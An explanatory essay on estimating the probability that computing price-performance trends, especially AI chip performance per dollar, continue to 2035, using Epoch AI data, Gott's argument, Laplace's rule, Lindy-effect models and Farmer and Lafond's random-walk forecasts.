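# How likely a computing trend is to last another decade, and how to forecast on the assumption that it does

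## Computing trends and what it means for one to continue

A computing trend is a measured quantity, such as the number of calculations per second that a dollar buys, which has changed by roughly the same percentage every year. Such growth compounds, like money at a fixed rate of interest. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI and its hardware, cites an estimate that the computing power a dollar buys on ordinary processors has grown tenfold every 7.7 years since 1940, a record long enough to make extrapolation tempting. A forecaster who expects some event in the 2030s because computing will be far cheaper by then is claiming both that the trend will continue and that the event will follow if it does. The forecaster can give the first claim its own probability after specifying which quantity will grow, by how much and by when.

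### Rates, doubling times and logarithmic scales

A quantity that grows at a rate *g* a year multiplies by (1 + *g*)ᵗ over *t* years. For a tenfold rise in ten years, (1 + *g*)¹⁰ = 10, so *g* is the tenth root of 10, less 1, or about 26% a year. The doubling time is ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*), or about three years. "Tenfold in ten years", "26% a year" and "a doubling every three years" therefore describe the same pace, and writers on computing switch between them.

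On a logarithmic scale, equal distances represent equal multiples, so the step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the step from 10 to 100. Constant percentage growth appears as a straight line whose slope gives the growth rate. A lasting bend in the line means the trend has broken, whereas a wobble that returns to the line is a temporary deviation. Small differences in slope have large effects over a decade. Growth of 26% a year multiplies a quantity by 10 in ten years, while 49% a year multiplies it by 54.

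### Moore's two forecasts

Moore's law, the best known of these trends, began as a forecast for about ten years. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, a short history of the law, Gordon Moore of Fairchild Semiconductor drew a line through just five points, covering 1959 to 1964, and extended it to 1975. He was tracking the number of components (transistors and the like) per chip at which each component is cheapest. Adding components spreads the cost of the package over more of them, but it also lowers the share of chips that work. Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, put the cheapest number at 50 and found that it had roughly doubled every year. He called the longer-term rate "a bit more uncertain" but expected it to stay "nearly constant for at least ten years", which would mean 65,000 components per chip by 1975. The article also forecast that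 by 1970 a component would cost a tenth as much to make as in 1965. That implies 58% more components per dollar each year, slower than the 100% annual growth in components per chip.

The component count grew roughly on schedule. In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975), by then at Intel, split the rise of about 65,000-fold in the sixteen years since the first planar transistor into larger chips (a factor of 20), finer lines (32) and a remainder of about 100 that he credited to "circuit and device cleverness", mainly designs that wasted less of the surface. He saw no reason for the first two to slow soon, but designers had nearly run out of wasted surface, so he expected at most another factor of four from cleverness. He therefore expected the pace to drop to about a doubling every two years by the end of the decade.

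A factor of 65,000 is sixteen doublings, and between six and seven of them came from cleverness. The remaining doublings, about nine over sixteen years, work out to one every 1.7 years, slightly faster than the pace he proposed. Another reason for the revision, according to the Computer History Museum, is that the newer data included more microprocessors, which were less dense than memory chips.

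Whether Moore expected the trend to continue after 1975 depends on what counts as continuing. He projected a doubling every two years, which gives a factor of 32 in a decade, compared with 1,024 at the old rate of one doubling a year. On that projection, a forecast of another ten years of annual doubling would have been far too high, but a forecast of at least a tenfold rise would have been correct by a wide margin.

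### Quantities that share the name

People now use "Moore's law" for at least four quantities, including transistors per chip and cost per transistor. Transistors per chip is the closest to the quantity Moore himself used, and chipmakers can raise it by shrinking the transistors or enlarging the chip. Cost per transistor also depends on the cost of the factory and how many working chips it produces. Neither measures how much computing gets done, because a given program may hardly use some of the chip's transistors.

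A third quantity is the speed of the fastest machine, which depends heavily on how much someone will pay for it. Epoch AI found that the performance of leading AI supercomputers has doubled every nine months, or grown about 2.5 times a year. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimates that their hardware cost has grown 1.9 times a year and their power needs 2.0 times. Computing per dollar has therefore grown only about 1.3 times a year (2.5 divided by 1.9), and the rest of the growth has come from bigger budgets. The leading machine of March 2025, xAI's Colossus, cost an estimated $7 billion. If the same trends continue, its successor in June 2030 would cost $200 billion and draw 9 gigawatts. This trend could stop because buyers are unwilling to spend that much, even if chips keep improving at their old rate.

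Performance per dollar does not depend on how much is spent in total. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2026) defines it as the calculations per second that one inflation-adjusted dollar buys when spent on a GPU (graphics processing unit), the type of chip that does most AI work. It is the most important measure for forecasting what a fixed budget will buy in 2035.

Two other fast-moving figures are easy to mistake for it. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, but that total rises with the number of chips sold as well as their quality. Roodman and Bye (2026) report in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given score on an AI test has fallen 13-fold a year. That figure includes improvements in the AI models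 themselves, so a forecaster who applied it to hardware alone would greatly overestimate the rate of progress.

### Performance per dollar now

The most direct current series comes from Epoch AI, which combines sales estimates and prices for 24 AI chips. For each quarter, Epoch divides the total computing performance of the chips sold by the total spent on them, in constant 2025 dollars, so widely bought chips count for more. The result rose from about 5.6 × 10¹¹ bit-operations per second per dollar in early 2023 to about 1.4 × 10¹² at the end of 2025. A bit-operation is a calculation weighted by the number of binary digits in the numbers it handles. An exponential curve fitted to the twelve quarters grows 49% a year, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%, and doubles every 1.7 years.

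Twelve quarters are little evidence for a ten-year forecast, though, and these twelve do not lie close to a line. Growth was about 6% a year until mid-2024. Then Nvidia's Blackwell generation came to account for most of the spending, and the series roughly doubled in a year. Growth from the first quarter to the last averaged about 40% a year, noticeably less than the fitted rate, because one large step late in a short series makes the fitted curve steeper. The interval of 36% to 66% reflects uncertainty about the average rate in those three years, not about the rate over the next ten.

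Epoch AI's older series covers a longer period and shows slower growth. Across 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021, performance per dollar for calculations on 32-bit numbers doubled every 2.46 years (95% interval 2.24 to 2.72), which is growth of about 33% a year. It doubled every 2.07 years for chips that machine-learning researchers typically used, and every 2.95 years for the chips with the best performance per dollar in each month. At that slower rate, a tenfold gain takes 9.81 years.

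The newest general estimate is closer to the older series than to the recent one. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), updated that November, says that computation per dollar has doubled roughly every 2.5 years since the early 2010s and that Blackwell fits the pattern. Its own example shows faster growth, however. Nvidia's H100 of 2022 does seventeen times as much computation per dollar as the P100 of 2016, which means it doubled about every year and a half. The rate varies considerably depending on whether the sample is one maker's flagships, every chip on the market, or the chips people bought. For a ten-year forecast, the long-run doubling time of about 2.5 years seems the safer starting point, though the faster recent rate is a reason to expect somewhat faster growth.

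### Number formats and memory

Much of the difference between series comes from what they count as an operation. Chips store each number in a fixed number of bits, and halving the bits makes numbers less precise but roughly doubles the calculations per second. AI developers have moved from 32 bits to 8 or 4, and Epoch AI sees little or no room to go lower. New formats also took three to four years to spread in past cycles. A series that counts all calculations equally therefore includes a gain that can hardly be repeated. Our World in Data's series counts only 32-bit arithmetic, so it leaves out much of what buyers gained.

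In a 2019 analysis by Bergal, which Epoch AI tabulates beside its older series, performance per dollar took 14.7 years to rise tenfold in 32-bit arithmetic, 10.0 years in 16-bit, and 6.1 years in a 16-bit mode that fuses a multiplication with an addition. Epoch AI distrusts the last figure, suspecting that it rests on only nine data points. On these figures, a bet on "tenfold in ten years" would have been lost in 32-bit, too close to call in 16-bit, and won in the fused mode. To account for these differences, Epoch AI's current series weights each operation by its number of bits, so an 8-bit operation counts for a quarter of a 32-bit one, and switching to shorter numbers does not by itself raise measured performance.

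A chip that serves an AI model must hold and move large amounts of data, which peak calculations per second don't measure. By May 2026, memory made up nearly two-thirds of AI chips' component costs, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. In *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, Li (2026) built a fuller index of inference, the running of a trained model to answer requests, that includes memory and the links between chips. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li then applied the index to the stock of AI chips and found that capacity for "agentic" work, in which a model carries out long tasks, grew 4.6 times in a year, while capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6 times.

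Those figures are totals for all chips sold, so they don't directly measure how much computing a dollar buys. But they show how much a growth rate can depend on the choice of workload. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, gives reasons why a forecaster should be wary of extending the faster trend. The index models requests with 262,000 tokens (fragments of text) already in memory, and it rates Nvidia's GB300 at eight times the older H200. In a check on a real model, the GB300 reached about half its predicted throughput. Epoch AI expects a gain of only about 2.2 times from the move to Nvidia's next platform.

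Specifications can also understate a gain. SemiAnalysis' *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar* compares two generations of Nvidia rack systems on one model. It puts the gain in performance per dollar at 1.25 times on paper and as much as 2.31 times in measurement, because the extra memory allowed more efficient arrangements of the work. Peak performance per dollar is a rough guide to what users get, but anyone can compute it from a specification and a price, which is necessary for a claim that somebody must check in 2035.

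### Probability, priors and conditions

The next decade will happen only once, so no one can count how often the trend survives it. The probability that it will survive is therefore subjective, meaning that it expresses how strongly a particular person expects this, given what they know. Someone who gives a claim a 70% probability should have no preference between winning a prize if the claim comes true and winning the same prize if they draw a red ball at random from an urn with 70 red balls in 100. Subjective probabilities are not arbitrary, because a forecaster's record can show whether the claims they give 70% come true about seven times in ten.

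A prior is the probability a person starts from before weighing specific evidence. For a computing trend, they might base it on the trend's age or on how other technologies fared, before considering evidence about chips, costs and physical limits.

A conditional probability is the probability of one thing if another is true. If it rains on 20 days out of 100 and the train is late on 10 of those 20, the probability of a late train given rain is 10/20, or 50%, whatever happens on the dry days. In symbols, P(late given rain) = P(late and rain) / P(rain). Someone can state this probability without expecting rain. Similarly, a forecaster can estimate how likely an outcome is if computing keeps getting cheaper while doubting that it will, and can account for that doubt separately.

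### Fixing the claim

A forecaster can't assign a probability to "the trend will continue" without defining what would count as failure. Extending some of the rates above for ten years gives very different results.

| Quantity | Source | Doubling time | Multiple after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of leading AI supercomputers | Epoch AI | 9 months | about 10,000 |
| Components per chip, 1975 forecast | Moore | 2 years | 32 |
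| Performance per dollar, AI chips bought 2023–2025 | Epoch AI | 1.7 years | 54 |
| Performance per dollar, 470 GPUs, 2006–2021 | Epoch AI | 2.46 years | 17 |
| Performance per dollar, best GPU of each month | Epoch AI | 2.95 years | 10.5 |

The multiples are simple extrapolations, and for performance per dollar they range from about 10 to 54. A forecaster who takes "continue" to mean "keep the recent rate" would require a 54-fold rise, while one who takes it to mean "get cheaper" would require hardly any. Both could interpret the same evidence in the same way and still report very different probabilities, because they are forecasting different outcomes.

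The running example therefore uses one fixed condition, **T: performance per dollar of AI chips rises at least tenfold from the end of 2025 to the end of 2035.** Performance per dollar means the operations per second that one inflation-adjusted dollar of hardware buys. The natural measure is Epoch AI's series of purchased chips, which weights operations by bits. On that series, T requires reaching about 1.4 × 10¹³ bit-operations per second per 2025 dollar. **Y** is the outcome the forecaster ultimately cares about, which T makes more likely but does not guarantee.

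T requires an average of 26% a year, below both the recent 49% and the longer-run 33%. T can therefore hold even if the trend breaks, provided the new rate isn't too low or the break comes late. T depends only on the two end points, so five flat years followed by a burst could satisfy it just as steady progress could.

T is harder to meet than it looks because it starts from the end of 2025, just after the Blackwell jump. Had the same tenfold rise been measured from mid-2024, the average would already have more than doubled by then. A large shift in spending towards chips like Google's TPU v6e could make T easier to meet by raising the average without new technology. The v6e already offered 3.6 × 10¹² bit-operations per second per dollar in 2025, about two and a half times the average. But part of that advantage comes from how Epoch AI records prices. It enters Google's chips at what Google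 pays its manufacturing partners and Nvidia's at what customers pay Nvidia.

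## Priors drawn from how long the trend has lasted

A trend's age is the easiest evidence to turn into a prior. Most people would expect a trend that has run for 60 years to run for another ten, and would be less sure about one that has run for three. Gott's argument, Laplace's rule of succession and the assumption of a constant hazard all turn that hunch into a probability that the trend will last *k* more years without a break. Lasting without a break is a stricter requirement than T, which can hold even if the trend breaks.

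### Gott's argument

In 1969 the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott visited the Berlin Wall, then eight years old, and wondered how long it would last. He knew little about the politics, but he was there only because he was on holiday, so he assumed that his visit fell at a random moment in the Wall's life. On that assumption, there was a 50% chance that he was seeing it in the middle half of its life, when its remaining life would be between one third of its age and three times its age. That meant between 2⅔ and 24 more years, as Gott (1997) recalled in *A grim reckoning*, and the Wall came down 20 years later.

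The reasoning works for any length of time. If the present is equally likely to fall anywhere in a trend's life, the chance that it falls in the first tenth is a tenth, and so on for every fraction. A trend of age *a* lasts at least *k* more years exactly when the present falls in the first *a*/(*a* + *k*) of its life. So:

P(at least *k* more years) = *a* / (*a* + *k*)

A trend that has lasted 60 years has a probability of 60/70, or 0.86, of lasting another ten, and an even chance of lasting another 60. This calculation assumes that an observer should not expect to occupy a special place or, in this case, a special time. Gott called this assumption the Copernican principle.

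Gott published the argument in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993) and tested a 95% version of it, which predicts that a thing will last for another 1/39 to 39 times its current age. He applied it to the 44 plays then running in New York and to 313 world leaders in power on the day the paper appeared. *The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023) reports that by 2016, all 42 plays that had closed and 94% of the leaders had fallen within the range. These results only weakly support the figure of 0.86, because the range is so wide that many different rules would pass the same test. For a trend 60 years old, it runs from a year and a half to 2,340 years.

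In *Predicting future duration from present age* (2008), the physicist Carlton Caves accepts Gott's argument for a thing picked at random whose age nobody has looked up. He argues that once the forecaster knows the age, the forecast depends on what they already believed about how long such things last in total. They rule out every lifetime shorter than the present age and keep their relative probabilities for the rest. The result matches Gott's formula only if the prior density for a total lifetime *L* is proportional to 1/*L*², which amounts to having no idea whether such things typically last for days or centuries.

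To make the point, Caves collected the ages of 24 dogs, picked the six that were over ten years old, and offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each that it would not reach twice its age. By Gott's rule each dog had an even chance of reaching that age, and Caves offered odds of two to one in Gott's favour. Gott declined, replying that his rule applied to a dog drawn at random from the whole sample. All six dogs had died by 2008, and Caves would have won every bet. Ord similarly observes that if someone guesses, in every year of every person's life, that the person's remaining life will equal their present age, half the guesses will be too high and half too low, but most will be badly wrong.

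So the prior of 0.86 depends both on the trend's age and on having no view about how long computing trends usually last.

### Laplace's rule of succession

Pierre-Simon Laplace reached almost the same number from a different starting point. He imagined an urn with an unknown proportion of black and white balls. Someone draws a ball, puts it back and draws again, and the first *n* balls are all white. If every proportion was equally likely beforehand, the probability that the next ball is white is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). If it is, the probability for the following ball is (*n* + 2)/(*n* + 3). Multiplying *k* of these fractions together cancels everything except the first numerator and the last denominator:

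P(*k* more successes after *n*) = (*n* + 1) / (*n* + 1 + *k*)

For a trend, each year without a break counts as a white ball. After 60 such years, the probability of ten more is 61/71, again 0.86. This assumes that the trend has the same chance of breaking every year and that the forecaster initially has no idea what that chance is.

The trials in the rule don't have to be years. If they are decades, the same trend has had six successes and needs one more, which gives 7/8, or 0.88. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, trace this kind of discrepancy to the prior implied by each choice of trial length. Counting in decades implies a 1/2 chance that the trend survives its first ten years, while counting in years implies a 1/11 chance. As the trials get shorter, the answer approaches 1/(1 + *k*/*a*), which is Gott's formula written another way. They recommend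 using that limit so that the unit of time no longer matters.

For a 60-year-old trend, the choice of prior changes the probability of lasting another ten years by only about 0.02. The choice matters more for a young trend, because there is less evidence to outweigh the prior. For a 20-year-old trend, the probability is 0.67 using Gott's method, 0.68 using Laplace's rule with yearly trials, and 0.75 using Laplace's rule with ten-year trials.

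### The starting date

Reducing a trend's assumed age from 60 years to 20 lowers the probability that it lasts another decade from 0.86 to 0.67, whereas switching between Gott's formula and Laplace's yearly one changes it by about 0.01 at most. The forecaster's main decision is therefore which start date to use, and several are defensible for computing.

| Start | What began then | Age at end of 2025 | Gott | Laplace, yearly |
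|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 | Long-run estimate for ordinary processors | 85 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| 1965 | Moore's forecast for components per chip | 60 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| 2006 | Epoch AI's series for GPUs | 20 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| 2023 | Epoch AI's series for purchased AI chips | 3 | 0.23 | 0.29 |

The 2023 date is the easiest to reject, because it marks when the measurements start, not when chips began to improve. The same objection applies less strongly to 2006, since GPUs are much closer to the subject of T than the processors of the 1940s were. The 1965 date comes from the trend in a different quantity, components per chip. Using it is reasonable if the same manufacturing improvements have driven both trends, but less so if AI chips owe much of their progress to one-off changes such as shorter number formats.

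*Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* recommends starting the count when the event first becomes considerably more likely. For example, a building can't collapse before it is built, so the years before its completion are no evidence of its strength. When no date stands out, the paper recommends trying several and averaging the results. With starting dates of 1940, 1965 and 2006, the average probability that the trend lasts another decade is about 0.81.

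A more elaborate version weights each start date by how well the rule, applied from that date, would have predicted the trend's survival so far. Under Laplace's yearly rule, a new trend has a 1/(*n* + 1) chance of surviving its first *n* years, or 1 in 61 for 60 years. The weighting therefore gives the latest date the most weight and lowers the average to 0.75. Much of that shift comes from the low odds of survival the rule gives new trends, so the simple average seems the better choice. Without other information, about 0.8 is a fair prior for ten more years without a break.

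### Constant hazards and the Lindy effect

A trend's hazard is its probability per year of breaking, given that it hasn't broken yet. If the hazard is a known constant *h*, the trend's probability of surviving *k* more years is exp(−*hk*), regardless of its age. Similarly, a radioactive atom that has lasted a million years is as likely to decay tomorrow as a new one of the same kind. But we can't determine *h* from a trend that has never broken. If we guess one break every 60 years, the probability of lasting another decade is exp(−10/60), or 0.85.

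Under Gott's formula, the hazard is 1 divided by the trend's age in years, so it falls from 1.7% a year at age 60 to 1.4% at age 70. A constant hazard of 1.54% a year would give a 60-year-old trend the same chance of lasting another ten years.

| Years ahead | Gott, age 60 | Constant hazard of 1.54% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| 20 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| 30 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| 60 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

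Gott's rule and the constant hazard give similar probabilities for 20 or 30 years ahead, but they diverge faster for a young trend. For a trend aged 20, with the two again matched at ten years, Gott's rule gives a probability of 0.50 that it lasts 20 more years and 0.40 that it lasts 30, while the constant hazard gives 0.44 and 0.30. A mistake about the shape of the hazard affects a forecast that ends in 2035 much less than a mistake about the starting date.

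The Lindy effect is the tendency for things with longer pasts to have longer futures. The mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot named it after an anecdote about comedians' careers. The effect occurs whenever the hazard falls with age, and *The Lindy effect* (2012), a blog post on the mathematics, notes that the qualitative result doesn't depend on the hazard following Gott's exact curve. Ord shows that a trend doesn't have to become sturdier as it ages for the effect to hold.

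Suppose the hazard is constant but unknown, and equally likely to be anything from zero to some maximum *K*. The probability of surviving to age *t*, averaged over all those hazards, is (1 − e^(−*Kt*))/(*Kt*), which is roughly 1/(*Kt*) when *Kt* is large. Dividing the value for age *a* + *k* by the value for age *a* gives the probability that a trend of age *a* lasts another *k* years. This is roughly *a*/(*a* + *k*), which is Gott's formula again. A trend's hazard is the same at age 60 as it was at 20, but trends with high hazards rarely reach 60, so one that does probably has a low hazard.

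The effect holds even if the hazard grows in proportion to the trend's age, with only the speed of that growth uncertain. Ord's result then becomes (*a*/(*a* + *k*))², or 0.73 for ten more years at age 60. The popular version of the Lindy effect in Mandelbrot and Nassim Taleb, in which a thing's average remaining life equals its age, gives the same figure. Gott's 0.86 corresponds to the version in which the median remaining life equals its age. In another model, suggested by Taleb, a thing's robustness varies randomly until it hits a floor, which gives the square root of Gott's fraction, or 0.93. Calling computing trends "Lindy" without specifying the model could therefore mean any probability from 0.73 to 0.93.

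Ord also notes that the long-run effect occurs only if the hazard might be arbitrarily close to zero. If the forecaster is certain that it is at least 1% a year, perhaps because wars and gluts of investment always pose some risk, the probability in Ord's model must be multiplied by exp(−0.01*k*). The ten-year probability falls from 0.86 to 0.78, and the thirty-year one from 0.67 to 0.49. The Lindy effect fades as the horizon lengthens, because the forecaster can no longer conclude from long survival that the trend is almost safe.

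### Semi-informative priors

Before the first trial, Laplace's rule oddly gives an event a 50% chance of happening on that trial and, if trials are yearly, a 91% chance of happening within ten years. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, ran into this problem when estimating when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive. AGI here means software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human at no greater cost. Under Laplace's rule, researchers who began work in 1956 would have had a 50% chance of building it in their first year.

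Davidson's solution was to replace the 50% with a first-trial probability based on comparable cases. If that probability is 1/*m*, then after *n* trials in which the event hasn't happened, the probability that it happens on the next is:

1 / (*m* + *n*/*v*)

Here *v* is the number of "virtual successes", imaginary past occurrences of the event that the forecaster counts along with the real ones. The larger *v* is, the more slowly new evidence shifts the forecaster's initial belief. Laplace's rule is the case where *m* is 2 and *v* is 1.

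The same algebra applies to a trend if we treat a break in the trend as the event. With one virtual success, the probability of *k* more unbroken years is (*n* + *m* − 1)/(*n* + *m* − 1 + *k*). For the next ten years, this gives the following results.

| Probability of a break in the first year | Trend 60 years old | Trend 20 years old |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| 1/10 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
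| 1/50 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| 1/100 | 0.94 | 0.92 |

Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) describes the framework as leaning "very heavily on the first-trial probability", which depends on a subjective choice of comparison cases. The criticism is fair, and for a young trend this probability largely determines the forecast. For a 20-year-old trend, the chance of a break within ten years drops from 32% in the top row to 8% in the bottom row. For a 60-year-old trend, it drops from 14% to 6%. The trend's record has more influence by then, but changing the first-trial probability still more than halves the risk.

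The number of virtual successes matters too, although Davidson keeps it between 0.5 and 1. With a first-year probability of 1/50 and ten virtual successes, the figures for the two trends become 0.84 and 0.82, so the 40 extra years of survival make little difference. This prior is close to assuming a fixed hazard of 2% a year.

A reader's comment on *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* rejected the idea of a clear-cut first trial. This objection seems stronger for a trend than for an invention, because nobody can see a trend after one year. Moore had five data points before he drew his line. The first-trial probability is best read as the chance that a trend breaks in the year after someone first had enough data to identify it.

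Davidson's preferred first-trial probabilities, between 1/1000 and 1/100, do not apply to the end of a trend. He based them on how long scientists took to reach ambitious goals, how often transformative inventions appeared and how long mathematicians took to settle famous conjectures. None of these shows how often a steady rate of improvement ends. To estimate that, a forecaster needs the record of trends in other technologies.

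Davidson also considered alternatives to treating each calendar year as a trial. If each unit of research effort carries the same chance of a break, and the industry puts in as much effort over the next ten years as over the previous 60, Laplace's rule gives the trend about a 0.5 chance of lasting the decade. Davidson preferred to count each fixed percentage increase in cumulative effort as a trial, so that a steadily growing field goes through the same number of trials every year. This gives roughly the same answer as calendar years. The choice between the two effort-based methods depends on whether each doubling of effort produces a steady amount of progress, which can't be determined from the trend's age alone.

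All these rules have a more basic limit. Laplace's rule is appropriate only when a thing's past duration is the main reason to expect it to continue. Davidson's *Report on Semi-Informative Priors* gives the example of a building that has stood for a month. Nobody would guess that it has about a month left, because people know how long buildings last.

### Selection, redefinition and known ends

People ask how long Moore's law will last because it has already lasted a long time, and nobody asks this about a trend that died after four years. Gott's argument assumes that the observer arrives at a random moment, and he accepted that it fails otherwise. Wedding guests can't use it to forecast the marriage, for example, because they are there to see the beginning. If nobody takes an interest in a trend until it has run for 20 years, the random moment falls in the period after that. Only 40 years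 of a 60-year-old trend then count, and the probability that it lasts another decade drops from 0.86 to 40/50, or 0.80. The correction is smaller for components per chip, since Moore noticed the trend within six years and the count of 60 years already starts from his article. Interest may also peak when a trend seems to be in trouble, which would place the present near the trend's end instead of at a random moment.

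Selection biases forecasts more if many trends share the same hazard. If 100 trends each have a constant 4% chance a year of breaking, about nine will last 60 years by luck. A forecaster who studies only those nine and applies Gott's formula will give each a 0.86 probability of lasting ten more years. The true probability is 0.67, regardless of the trend's age. The forecaster can detect this error by also studying the trends that broke.

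Another difficulty is that people can redefine a trend when it breaks. *Bathing Machines and the Lindy Effect* includes "How do you define the thing?" among its complaints about Lindy forecasts. Moore, for example, slowed his own forecast in 1975, but people kept calling it Moore's law. If the slower trend counts as a new one, it was 50 years old at the end of 2025, and Gott's formula gives a 0.83 probability that it lasts another decade. If the revision counts instead as one break in a 60-year record, the version of Laplace's rule from Sevilla and Erdil gives (60/70)², or 0.73. A forecaster who says the trend has lasted all 60 years must also count a similar slowdown in the next ten as survival.

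T avoids this problem for the future because it requires a fixed multiple of a fixed quantity by a fixed date. It also leaves some slack. If performance per dollar doubles every 2.5 years, it rises tenfold in 8.3 years, and T would hold even if progress then stopped. The trend therefore needs to last 8.3 more years instead of ten, which raises the probability from 0.86 to 0.88. If a break only halved the growth rate, T would need 6.6 unbroken years, and the probability would be 0.90. These figures assume that an unbroken trend follows its line exactly. Real series deviate from their trend lines, which is the reason for random-walk forecasts, and a bad year in 2035 could use up the slack.

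The objection that could matter most is that a process with a known end isn't Lindy. Human life is the standard example. The hazard of death rises exponentially in later life, and Ord shows that a hazard growing that fast cancels the Lindy effect. Caves concludes that Gott's rule is suitable only when the forecaster can't identify any relevant time scale, and Davidson lists as a weakness of his own framework that it leaves out any knowledge of an end-point. Computing trends also have possible end-points, including the known physical limits to how small a transistor can be.

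How far this lowers the 0.86 depends on when the trend might end. If the end is certain to come after 2035, the ten-year figure is almost unchanged, although the figures for 30 or 60 years could become worthless. A specific limit that might halt the trend before 2035 needs its own probability. If the forecaster puts that probability at 20% and treats it as independent of the ordinary hazard, the 0.86 falls to 0.8 × 0.86, or 0.69. At 50%, it falls to 0.43.

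## Priors drawn from the record of other technologies

The age-based prior of about 0.8 does not include the risk that ordinary bad years could make T fail without a break in the trend. To estimate that risk, a forecaster needs to know how far steady trends usually vary over ten years. A single computing trend covers too few separate decades to show this, but the forecaster can estimate it from the price histories of dozens of other technologies, from memory chips to industrial chemicals.

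### Random walks with drift

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, used such histories to work out how large the error of a trend forecast should be. They work with the natural logarithm of a technology's unit cost. A tenfold rise in performance per dollar is a tenfold fall in the cost of a unit of performance, so the method applies directly to T. Their basic model is:

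*y*ₜ = *y*ₜ₋₁ + *μ* + *n*ₜ

Here *y*ₜ is the log cost in year *t*, *μ* is the drift (the average yearly change) and *n*ₜ is a random shock. The shocks average zero, and their standard deviation *K* is the technology's volatility. A series that moves this way is a random walk with drift.

The average of the last *m* yearly changes in log cost estimates the drift, and their standard deviation estimates the volatility. The forecast log cost *τ* years ahead is the latest log cost plus *τ* times the estimated drift. The intermediate values cancel in the average, so the estimated drift depends only on the first and last costs in the record.

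The more familiar method is to fit a straight line through all the points. This treats each year's deviation from the line as temporary, so a good year has no effect on the level ten years later. In a random walk, every shock permanently changes the level. T starts just after the Blackwell jump, so a fitted line would treat part of that jump as progress that came early and would be offset by slower growth later. A random walk forecast would keep the whole jump and add normal growth to it. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk gave better forecasts on average, especially over short periods.

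If the model is right, the expected squared error of the forecast is:

*K*²(*τ* + *τ*²/*m*)

The first term comes from future shocks. Each year adds an independent shock with variance *K*², so *τ* years contribute *τK*². The second term comes from not knowing the true drift. An average of *m* past changes has variance *K*²/*m*, and the forecast multiplies any error in that average by *τ*, which multiplies the variance by *τ*². For a ten-year forecast from 36 past changes, the two terms are 10*K*² and 2.8*K*², so most of the uncertainty comes from future shocks. With five past changes, they are 10*K*² and 20*K*², so most of it comes from error in the estimated drift.

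The volatility is itself an estimate, which makes extreme errors somewhat more likely than under a normal distribution. Farmer and Lafond therefore use Student's *t* distribution with *m* − 1 degrees of freedom, a bell curve with thicker tails. When *m* is 3, the variance of this distribution is infinite. Three years of annual data on purchased AI chips are therefore far too few for this method, even though they give the most direct measure of T.

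The formula also assumes that one year's shock says nothing about the next. In practice, a fast year tends to follow a fast year, a pattern called positive autocorrelation. Farmer and Lafond represent it by letting a fraction *θ* of each year's shock recur in the following year. The squared error then becomes:

*K*²/(1 + *θ*²) × [−2*θ* + (1 + 2(*m* − 1)*θ*/*m* + *θ*²)(*τ* + *τ*²/*m*)]

When *θ* is zero, this reduces to the simpler formula. Positive autocorrelation widens the range because bad years come in runs and cancel out less often. At 0.63, the value Farmer and Lafond prefer, the squared error over a long period is nearly double what the simpler formula gives.

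### The test on 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond began with cost histories for 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. They then made hindcasts, which are forecasts from a past date using only data up to that date. Each hindcast used six years of costs, or five year-to-year changes, and they made one for every possible starting year and every horizon up to 20 years, 6,391 in all. They divided each error by the technology's estimated volatility so that they could pool results from technologies as different as milk and microchips.

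The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but without autocorrelation it predicted squared errors about half as large as the actual ones. With *θ* at 0.63, the predictions matched at almost every horizon, and the pooled errors followed the predicted *t* distribution closely enough to pass a statistical test. Farmer and Lafond chose 0.63 to make the errors match, which weakens this evidence. When they instead estimated *θ* from each technology's own history and averaged the results, they got 0.25, which failed the same test. The match at 0.63 is still some evidence for the formula, because a single adjustable number could easily have failed to fit both twenty horizons and the shape of the distribution.

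They also varied the length of the record, *m*. Errors shrank as *m* rose from 4 to 16, by roughly the amount expected if each technology's drift is constant. If drifts changed often, a short record would give better forecasts because it would leave out outdated data. For AI chips, this favours using the rate measured over 15 or 20 years rather than the faster rate of the last three.

The sample is strange for a forecast about chips. Of the 53 technologies, 39 are chemicals or metals, and many of their records stop around 1970 because they come from a 1972 book by the Boston Consulting Group. Only four are classed as hardware: transistors, DRAM (the main working memory of computers), hard disks and laser diodes. Longer records also allow many more hindcasts. American milk, with 79 years of data, accounts for 1,270 of the 6,391 hindcasts, or about a fifth. Farmer and Lafond report that the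 results stay qualitatively the same when every technology gets equal weight, or when half of the technologies are dropped at random.

Their worked example was the price of solar modules, which had fallen about 10% a year since 1980. Using 33 past changes, a volatility of 0.15 and *θ* at 0.63, they estimated about a 5% chance that the 2030 price would be no lower than the 2013 price of $0.82 per watt. The middle of their forecast for 2030 works out at about 15 cents. Module prices have since fallen well below the 2013 level, so a 2030 price that high now looks very unlikely. This is a weak test of the method, since almost any forecast of continued decline would have passed it.

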